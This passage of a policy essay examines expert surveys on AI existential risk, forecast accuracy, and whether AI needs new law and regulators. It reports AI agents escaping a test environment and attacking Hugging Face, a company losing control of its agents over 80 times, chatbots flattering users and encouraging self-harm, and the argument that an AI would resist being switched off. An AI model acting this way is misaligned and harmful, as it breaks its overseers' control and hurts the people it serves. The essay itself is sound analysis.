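| No special rules | 0.03 × 20 = 0.60 |
| Full special rules now | 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 |
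| Reporting first, if it gives warning in time in two-thirds of dangerous cases | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35 |
| Reporting first, if it gives warning in time in one-tenth of dangerous cases | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.69 |

Reporting is best if the warning usually comes in time, but worse than doing nothing if it usually comes too late. So people who agree about the size of the danger can reasonably disagree about staged rules if they differ on how fast AI will improve. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

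Staged rules must also be reversible in practice, and American states were slow to repeal their HIV consent rules. But a legislature can still repeal a rule it no longer needs, whereas a company cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

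## Judging the agreement and disagreement about AI risk

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, stated in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that "experts agree" that racing to build self-improving AI is dangerous. Yet *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar permanence. Both can cite real experts, but they reach opposite conclusions largely because those experts are different people answering different questions.

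### What researchers say

O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited. The 3 percent figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Another 4 percent named alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation.

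In its 2023 survey, which included the question about Millennium Prize problems, AI Impacts instead asked for the probability of human extinction or something similar. The *FAQ* on its methods reports that 15 percent of those invited took part and that their median estimate was 5 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

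These results are compatible. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and widespread fake news is nearly certain may well name fake news as the main worry. An open question that allows one answer cannot show how many people take extinction seriously, and a question about extinction may suggest the idea to people who would never have raised it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them for that reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Both surveys ended before AI agents could work alone for hours.

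Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer answers, from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. One question, how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, is close to asking whether AI is unprecedented. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will be the technology of the century, like electricity, 24 percent that it will be on the scale of agriculture, and 11 percent that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, is therefore the single most likely answer, but the experts think AI is equally likely to be bigger than that.

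A technology can be important without being dangerous, however, and 57.5 percent of the same experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years.

Smaller and more select groups sound more worried. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe risks. Academics were more sceptical than people at AI companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. In the 2024 survey, four in ten had said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible (Tech Brew, 2025). Opinion may have hardened, but the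 two surveys asked different people different questions, so their figures do not establish a trend.

National security experts are a useful check because most of them come from outside the AI field. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to keep America's lead. Each person chose their own level, so the figure does not measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that most of them thought the danger came from the scale and speed of attacks, and few expected wholly new kinds of attack.

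### How independent are the worriers?

Before the discussion at a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50 percent, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to come. A poll of people who work on AI risk is skewed in the same way, since few would take such a job if they thought the risk was negligible.

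People in the field also have funding and reading in common. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. It has supported MATS, a programme that has trained many safety researchers. It has also supported AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which measure opinion about AI risk and so share a funder with the people who worry most about it. Many people in the field learned its main arguments from the same few sources, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the forum LessWrong.

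In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that forums, career advice, prize competitions and forecasting reinforce one another and so sustain this community's beliefs. Some members similarly complain that organisers of its gatherings invite people who mostly share a set of ideas, circulate essays by the best-known among them, poll the guests and then announce that leaders agree. Organisers have replied that many guests had formed their views long before, and that the guests' poll answers varied widely. The complaint and the reply can both be true, because people can disagree about a number while sharing the assumptions behind it.

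AI Impacts has the most detailed answer to the charge of bias. Its survey invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid participants so that indifferent researchers would answer too. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate was still 5 percent. AI Impacts also says it has had little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find.

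This is a good answer to the charge that enthusiasts inflated the result. But respondents who can hardly remember thinking about a question have no research of their own to contribute, and they may give 5 percent as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but who knows". The same caution applies to researchers who are not worried. Field earlier surveyed 111 experts, and only 21 percent of them had heard of instrumental convergence, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Instrumental convergence is the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and people who have never heard of it can't be counted as having rejected it.

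Claims of consensus often leave out the people who disagree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt, describes "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38 percent of researchers in the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The other 62 percent gave it a lower chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) openly sets out to summarise points of agreement, but those points are mainly about which research to do, and someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely could agree with most of them.

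Agreement among AI models is the clearest case of agreement that adds little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models the 2023 question, five times each in several settings. Averaging the five answers gave fairly stable results. But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably included reports of the 2023 survey. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimates from all 241 models would together be worth about two independent estimates.

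### Bringing sceptics and worriers together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts. As Hadshar describes it, participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives both to predict accurately and to write persuasive explanations. They did not persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

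The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, who spent weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Neither group moved far. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 ended at 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which even the sceptics gave a very bad outcome a substantial chance, so much of the dispute was about how quickly AI might cause such an outcome. They also started from different assumptions, since the sceptics thought the world rarely changes that abruptly and wanted strong evidence that it was about to.

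Events have narrowed the disagreement more than discussion has. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts on the institute's panel raised their average rating of AI's importance from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The shift was modest, though, since 74 percent of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. The two groups also aren't the sceptics and worriers of 2023, and a person can rate AI as more important without becoming more afraid of it.

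### What each side stands to gain

In July 2026, employees of AI companies used *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatures by 29 July and 1,386 by September. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted governments to have the option to "buy time" but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

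People who ask for limits on their own industry deserve more attention than people who advertise it. But many thousands of others work at these companies, and those who disagreed had no statement to sign. Later signatories could also see who had signed before them. They also gave up little by asking, because a slowdown that applied to every company would not put anyone's employer behind its competitors.

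Resigning takes more sacrifice than making a statement. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how others at leading companies then spoke out. They may have adopted the view because others expressed it, in a cascade, or they may have held it all along and found it easier to say after Coxon did. Their earlier statements can help show which happened. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. He had already published a 22 percent estimate for an AI takeover in 2023, so he did not get his basic worry from Coxon.

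*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that company leaders cultivate alarm about AI as marketing, since a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. If marketing fully explained the alarm, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says that senior people instead softened their words for the press. He is one witness, and his post had 24 million views, but his account is the right sort of evidence for testing the marketing theory.

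What an insider admits also matters. A company gains by hinting that its product is immensely powerful, but much less by saying that it cannot control it, because that admission invites regulators and lawsuits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

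The heads of AI companies have mixed motives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares. When Amodei proposed legislation that month, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new rivals, so the charge is a reason to read the proposal closely, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

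Sacks is a technology investor. In 2025 other investors and OpenAI's president backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, left Meta that year to start a company based on a different kind of AI. His company would benefit if today's language models reached their limits. Scholars who study the present harms of AI compete with safety researchers for money and attention.

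Academics have a reputation to protect. After the "AI winters", when researchers who had promised too much lost their funding, the field came to value rigorous results over predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes this caution among academics at a meeting with safety researchers in October. It also mentions colleagues who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Perhaps they don't quite believe it, or perhaps they see nothing useful to do. Many people would also prefer the danger to be imaginary, and some enjoy feeling that they live at the turning point of history.

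### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts are harder to skew toward anyone's interests. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's round on science, surveyed 277 experts. Some of the other forecasts come from the groups already described.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% or 8.6% | Superforecasters and experts respectively, 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
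| AI tools make experienced programmers about 40% quicker | Economists and AI researchers, early 2025 | In METR's trial, programmers took 19% longer |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040: 60% | Median expert, August–September 2025 (LEAP) | Riemann proof, November 2026 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours | Median expert, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

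The forecast for the end of 2026 had nearly come true before the survey closed. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts were predicting 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's old rate. Progress had already sped up by then. The Millennium Prize forecast was not strictly wrong, because 2026 is before 2040, but a 60 percent chance spread evenly over fifteen years is only 4 percent a year.

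Forecasters on the website Metaculus did worse on the Riemann hypothesis. As late as July 2026 they expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not keep their predictions up to date, so the site's figures probably overstate their error. Claude did no better when asked about the next 40 days. It gave a chance of 0.05 percent and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

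People who expected slow progress in AI's abilities have therefore predicted poorly, above all in mathematics. The trial with programmers shows that people could also overestimate AI's practical usefulness, at least with the tools of early 2025. Some forecasts of harm were too high as well. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. No such attack is publicly known, but his warning was about what AI would make possible, and in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out that a new model would give that kind of help. The absence of an attack may reflect safeguards, a lack of people who want to attack, or remaining practical difficulties.

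Nobody has yet earned much authority on whether AI will lead to disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The experts were closer on the Olympiad question, where their forecast of 8.6 percent was almost four times the superforecasters'. That is a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how fast AI will progress in mathematics, but it is little evidence of whether fast progress leads to disaster.

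Expert predictions of dates have also shifted too much for any one figure to deserve much weight. The median date researchers gave for AI that can outperform people at all tasks was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress in AI or following an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away. That habit cannot explain the 2061 estimate, which was more than forty years away.

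### How much agreement adds

Most public arguments about AI risk rest on evidence that anyone can examine, such as METR's measurements, records of incidents and the history of earlier technologies. People who have already weighed this evidence should count expert opinion only for the experts' skill in interpreting it and their knowledge that outsiders lack. For example, if an expert became more worried because of the attack on Hugging Face, that worry is not further evidence for someone who has already taken the attack into account.

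Either group's opinion probably justifies changing the odds by a factor of two at most. If a person put the chance of losing control of AI at 6 percent after considering the direct evidence, doubling the odds out of respect for the worried experts would raise it to about 11 percent. Halving them out of respect for the superforecasters would lower it to about 3 percent, and doing both would leave it at 6 percent. Changing the estimate for a single premise of the argument can easily make a bigger difference.

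*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Together with the surveys, this agreement is enough to show that some people who understand AI are worried about it. A government that has ignored the subject because it believed no such people were worried should start investigating, even if it thinks they are probably wrong.

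Testimony deserves the most weight when it comes from people who have seen evidence the public has not. Staff at AI companies work with unreleased models and read internal incident reports, and some know the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. If they become more alarmed than outsiders who know the public evidence equally well, that suggests the hidden evidence is worse. But it could also be because worried people join these companies and talk mostly to one another. Governments could find out which by giving independent investigators access to the same evidence, including some who start out unconvinced.

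## Deciding whether AI needs new law, ethics and institutions

California has tried to obtain evidence of this kind with ordinary legal powers. In September 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and in November he sued the company under laws that do not mention AI. So existing law applies to AI companies. The failure claim is that existing law works badly or too late. A person can believe that AI is new and dangerous without accepting that claim.

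### What would make AI legally exceptional

Before today's AI existed, the legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that a technology is exceptional when bringing it into general use requires systematic change to the law or legal institutions to keep an existing balance of values or, if necessary, replace it. Passing a few laws about a technology, as dozens of states had already done for robots, isn't enough to make it exceptional. Nor does the technology have to escape ordinary law altogether, as some early writers on cyberlaw thought the internet would.

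Railways probably meet this definition. Negligence law predates railways, but Calo says railways arguably made it spread quickly as a measure of liability. Radio led the United States to create a new federal commission in the 1920s.

Calo expected robots and AI to have similar effects. They can do physical harm, they act in ways their designers did not anticipate, and people treat them as something between a tool and a person. In Iraq, for example, an American soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot. If nobody expected a machine's behaviour, its victim may be unable to show that the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law requires, and a prosecutor may be unable to show that anyone intended it.

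John Danaher, a philosopher of law, restated Calo's argument in an essay published by the IEET, a think tank. The first premise, which is only Calo's definition, is that a technology is moderately exceptional if its general use would force systematic legal change to preserve or replace a balance of values. The conclusion that robots are moderately exceptional therefore depends on the second premise, that robots would force such change. Danaher finds six reasons for this premise in Calo's article, including more liability without fault, a new kind of crime and a new regulator.

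Danaher is mostly persuaded, but he notices that many of the reasons concern the same problem, cases where nobody has to compensate an injured person. He adds that there may also be a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but the machine cannot deserve punishment and its makers did too little wrong to deserve it. He does not press another weakness in the argument, which is that six changes in six areas of law could count under the definition as either one systematic change or six ordinary repairs.

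Jack Balkin, another legal scholar, objects to the idea that a technology has essential qualities that determine its legal problems. Balkin (2015) writes in *The Path of Robotics Law* that people thirty years earlier might have said the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In his view, problems come from how people use a technology and from existing law. Physical injury looks like the special problem of robots partly because judges and Congress had already limited liability for the economic harm that software and online services cause.

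Balkin's objection is a good reason not to write AI rules around what AI is like at the time, though it does not show that AI needs no new rules. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how policymakers spent a decade writing AI rules for systems that do one job, such as ranking job applicants. An auditor can test such a system against known outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single job to test. A bill in New Mexico defined AI broadly enough to include general-purpose models, but required disclosures that make sense only for single-job systems. Laws against discrimination in hiring, which do not mention AI, still apply to employers who use either kind of system.

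### Whether AI needs its own ethics

Philosophers had a similar dispute about computers. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers create "policy vacuums" by letting people do things that nobody has rules for. Writing those rules may require clearer concepts. For example, legislators could not decide how to protect a computer program until they decided whether it was more like a text or a machine.

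Walter Maner went further in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), arguing that some ethical problems could not exist without computers and have no satisfactory analogy elsewhere. One of his examples is a hospital computer system in Washington that counted the days since 1 January 1900. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768, one more than the system could store, and all of it collapsed.

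Herman Tavani replied in *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics* (2002) that a unique technical feature does not imply a unique ethical problem. In the hospital case, only a computer could have failed in quite that way, but people were asking who is responsible for defective hospital equipment long before computers existed. Moor's more modest claim survives this objection, because a new situation may need a new rule even if the rule serves an old value.

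The University of Oxford's *Is AI Ethics Special?* takes a similar position, calling AI's ethical challenges distinctive but not necessarily unique. Genomics researchers, for instance, had already dealt with huge sets of personal data and projects so large that responsibility was unclear. One challenge it lists is more serious, because professional ethics usually assumes that professionals understand and can control what they provide. No engineer fully understands any of today's leading AI models, so none can vouch for them on that basis.

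*The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) argues that a separate field of ethics for generative AI must rest on a feature that matters ethically and sets the technology apart from others. Novelty alone cannot justify the field, and neither can claims about the technology's future. Klenk proposes "experience-as-real", meaning that these systems invite people to experience their output as if someone with intentions had produced it, even when they know that nobody did. He gives the example of a woman in a café who confides in a chatbot as an old friend.

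The nearest familiar case is ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that turned what people typed into questions. Some users confided in it too, but it could not give advice or remember them for years. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to matter for a lonely teenager. Klenk is right to demand an ethically significant feature, but the one he proposes covers only part of the subject. The attack on Hugging Face would have done the same damage if nobody had mistaken an AI agent for a person. Klenk leaves superintelligence aside because his subject is technology that people experience as human-like.

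### Harm to people who use chatbots

The feature Klenk describes is also central to recent lawsuits. In October 2026, eight U.S. states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves. OpenAI says it has built in protections for young people, including parental controls.

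These suits need no new legal ideas. A company that tells parents a product is safe for children when it knows otherwise has deceived them, whatever the product is. Florida had sued in June, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the state's claims as unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, all of which predate chatbots.

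However, legal action lags behind the harm. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the first state sued three and a half years later. States took even longer to sue social media companies over harm to children, so the delay is a better argument for faster consumer protection in general than for a special law on chatbots.

A lawsuit also binds only the companies in it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young people, but the safety measures it accepted did not apply to the rest of the industry, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI now says it wants policies for all AI companies, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this while it is being sued, but it is right that a teenager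 can move from a chatbot with safeguards to one without.

Some of the states want far more than consumer protection law usually provides. Xinhua reports that they seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values. A state judge would then have to decide what counts as proof of alignment. AI researchers disagree about this, and judges in different states could reach different answers. The old legal principle may cover such restrictions, but state courts lack the staff and expertise to supervise AI research.

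### The attack on Hugging Face

California's case is a harder test because OpenAI's agents caused damage before anyone had bought or used the models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably endangers or interferes with a whole community. Some nineteenth-century American courts treated a large store of gunpowder near houses as a nuisance before any of it had exploded. So in principle, old law can apply to a dangerous AI test before the model is released, and even before an accident.

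Calo expected unpredictable machines to strain the requirement of foreseeability. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment. The courts have not yet decided whether this is right. But negligence law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not each step that leads to it, and California says that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If so, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm.

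The requirement will be harder to meet when many people are involved. A single company built the models, removed the safeguards and ran the test in July. But if a stranger modifies a freely available model, a second company sells access to it and a customer connects it to a bank account, perhaps none of them could have foreseen the result. Balkin identified this problem in 2015, and Wang and colleagues think it has grown.

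Criminal law has a clearer gap. The main American law on computer crime punishes people who intentionally break into computers. If nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, the company probably did not commit that crime, though a person who did the same thing could go to prison. Calo suggested making it a minor offence to deploy a technology that is capable of a specific harm and then causes it. Britain has had a similar rule for companies since July 2011. A company whose agent pays a bribe is guilty of an offence unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery, and large companies now face a comparable rule for fraud. Legislators could extend this approach to computer break-ins without deciding that AI is exceptional.

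The most serious weakness of existing law in this case is a lack of information. Nobody outside OpenAI could see what its agents were doing, whereas neighbours could see a gunpowder store. California says the company itself learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it has refused to give details of all these incidents and has answered subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a similar demand by 15 states.

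Litigation is also slow relative to AI progress. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) shows that the state was formally investigating by August, the month after the attack. It sued in November. Four months is quick for a lawsuit of this size, but by METR's latest estimate, AI time horizons more than double in that time. By the time a court rules on the July models, OpenAI will have long since replaced them.

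### Rules that apply before release

Suing after the event also fails when the damage is more than anyone can pay, or when it is human extinction and nobody is left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs an experiment with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If removing the danger would cost the company $20 billion, society should want it to spend the money, but its shareholders would expect to lose less by taking the risk.

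The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules that apply in advance are better than lawsuits when injurers cannot pay for the harm they might do, when they are likely to escape being sued, or when regulators know more about the risk than they do. AI companies could not pay for the harm in the worst cases, and they may also be likely to escape being sued. But they know much more about their models than any government does, which is a reason to begin with rules that give the government information.

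Some laws written for AI also leave a gap before release. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know that training a general-purpose model will take more than a set amount of computing, but an attack that escaped from a supposedly isolated test could still fall outside most of the Act. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of a reportable loss of control includes only cases that cause death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified under that heading, although the old law of nuisance was broad enough to cover it.

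The plan in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would apply much earlier. It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is stricter. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

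| Measure | Does it apply before release? | Could a rule that does not mention AI do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on apps that make fake nude images, from December 2026 | No, it covers apps on the market | Largely, by banning any tool made for that purpose |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mostly not, they cover products on the market | In part, since discrimination law covers any hiring method |
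| Evaluators inside AI companies (Amodei) | Yes | In part, since bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next (Amodei) | Yes | No |
| A ban on superintelligent AI (Sanders and Casar) | Yes | No |

The postponement in the table and the ban on "nudification" apps both come from a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many countries already punished people for sharing such images, but that does not stop someone from making them or selling an app that does. Skilled forgers could always fake a nude photograph, but now that anyone can do it in seconds, the difference of degree justifies a new rule against the tool itself.

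Evaluators already working inside a company could have seen the warning signs before the July attack, but a prosecutor could not. If the evaluators had reported those signs, the government would not have needed to spend months on subpoenas. The proposal depends on evaluators being independent and having enough time and skill to understand what they see. The main reason for it is that the activity is dangerous and outsiders cannot observe it. Governments put inspectors in nuclear plants for the same reason, and it applies to AI whether or not AI is unprecedented.

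The compulsory wait and the ban depend much more on what is special about AI. A wait makes sense if models are improving their successors so fast that a serious problem could grow before anyone noticed it. It would help only if evaluators could find the problem within 60 to 90 days, and California took longer than that just to file its suit. The ban makes sense only to someone who believes both that superintelligent AI is likely enough to be disastrous and that milder rules would fail to prevent the disaster. Someone who puts the danger above the threshold for special rules could still prefer the milder ones. Congress could pass a ban without other countries' agreement, as it passed the Atomic Energy Act, but the ban would not bind those countries.

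People who reject a ban can still see a case for a specialised regulator. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that technology companies have left government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned" when they apply existing competition and copyright law. But a new regulator would not necessarily be better staffed than an existing one. If Congress would pay for the experts in either case, adding them to an existing regulator would be quicker.

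### When a rule should name the technology

A rule that applies in advance does not have to mention AI. A neutral rule could require anyone testing software that can break into other people's computers to isolate it and report any escape. That would cover both OpenAI's hacking test and a laboratory that studies computer viruses. It would be fairer than a rule for AI alone, and it would still apply if somebody built a dangerous system by another method.

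Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target uses and effects, and rely only sparingly on technical measures such as model size. They argue that rules for general-purpose models themselves tend to be broad but shallow, because a model that writes children's stories and legal documents has no single set of risks. This argument is persuasive for most harms to users, but less so for danger before release, when the model has no users and the developer's own experiments create the risk. A rule about those experiments would still fit the spirit of their advice, because it would regulate an activity.

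Neutral wording fails when it covers too much. A rule about "software that helps to write better software" would include tools that programmers have used for decades, so a rule about recursive self-improvement has to name AI. A specific rule may also be better when a neutral one would extend to technologies that nobody has considered. The legal scholar Paul Ohm made this argument about surveillance in 2010. If a law lets police intercept only one kind of message, legislators have to think again when people start using another, whereas a neutral law gives police the new power without a debate.

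Technical measures can be useful for deciding which companies a rule covers because they are easy to check, but they go out of date. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a developer could build the same model with an eighth of the computing, and a fixed limit would no longer cover it. A regulator would have to lower the limit regularly or add a test of what the model can do. The rule should also have an expiry condition, as the HIV consent rules should have had.

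Policies can govern AI even if "AI" is not a single kind of technology. "Vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries, and traffic law works because legislators divide vehicles into classes where the difference matters. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore go too far when they argue that, without a single kind of technology to govern, such policies will necessarily fail. Their objection does count against bills that define AI so broadly that they apply the same duty to a spam filter and an agent that can attack a network.

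### Asking for lighter duties

Companies can also use exceptionalism to win lighter duties than others have, as online services did with Section 230. *The Myth of AI Exceptionalism* says that presenting AI as radically new serves particular economic and political interests. More specifically, Luccioni and LaCroix say that technology leaders warn of AI's dangers while demanding subsidised energy infrastructure and relaxed environmental oversight so they can build faster than China.

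A data centre draws on the same sources of electricity and water whether it trains a language model or stores holiday photographs, so AI's novelty is no reason to relax environmental rules meant to protect rivers and the power supply. A government might decide that winning a race with China is worth some environmental damage, but it should then defend that choice directly. Makers of batteries or steel could then ask for the same treatment.

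Copyright is less clear, because AI companies can gain from arguing either that AI is exceptional or that it resembles something ordinary. In 2025 OpenAI appealed to AI's exceptional importance when it told the American government that the race with China would effectively be over if American companies could not train on copyrighted work under fair use. The same year, a federal judge relied on a resemblance to something ordinary when he held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, comparing it to teaching schoolchildren to write. A critic who attacks only exceptionalism will miss arguments of the second kind.

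In 2025 Congress also considered stopping states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters complained that companies would face fifty different sets of rules. That is a real burden, but every national business faces it, and the usual remedy is a federal law that replaces the state ones. The proposal would have blocked the state rules without adding federal ones. Chesterman reports a more general fear outside the EU that new AI laws would drive innovation elsewhere. He also cites David Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

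Amodei calls for the government to have power to block his own company's training, which is hard to explain if companies call AI exceptional only to avoid regulation. His critics, though, suspect that such rules would burden smaller rivals more. Voluntary promises are more consistent with a wish to avoid regulation. Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House on 29 September 2026. The next day, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

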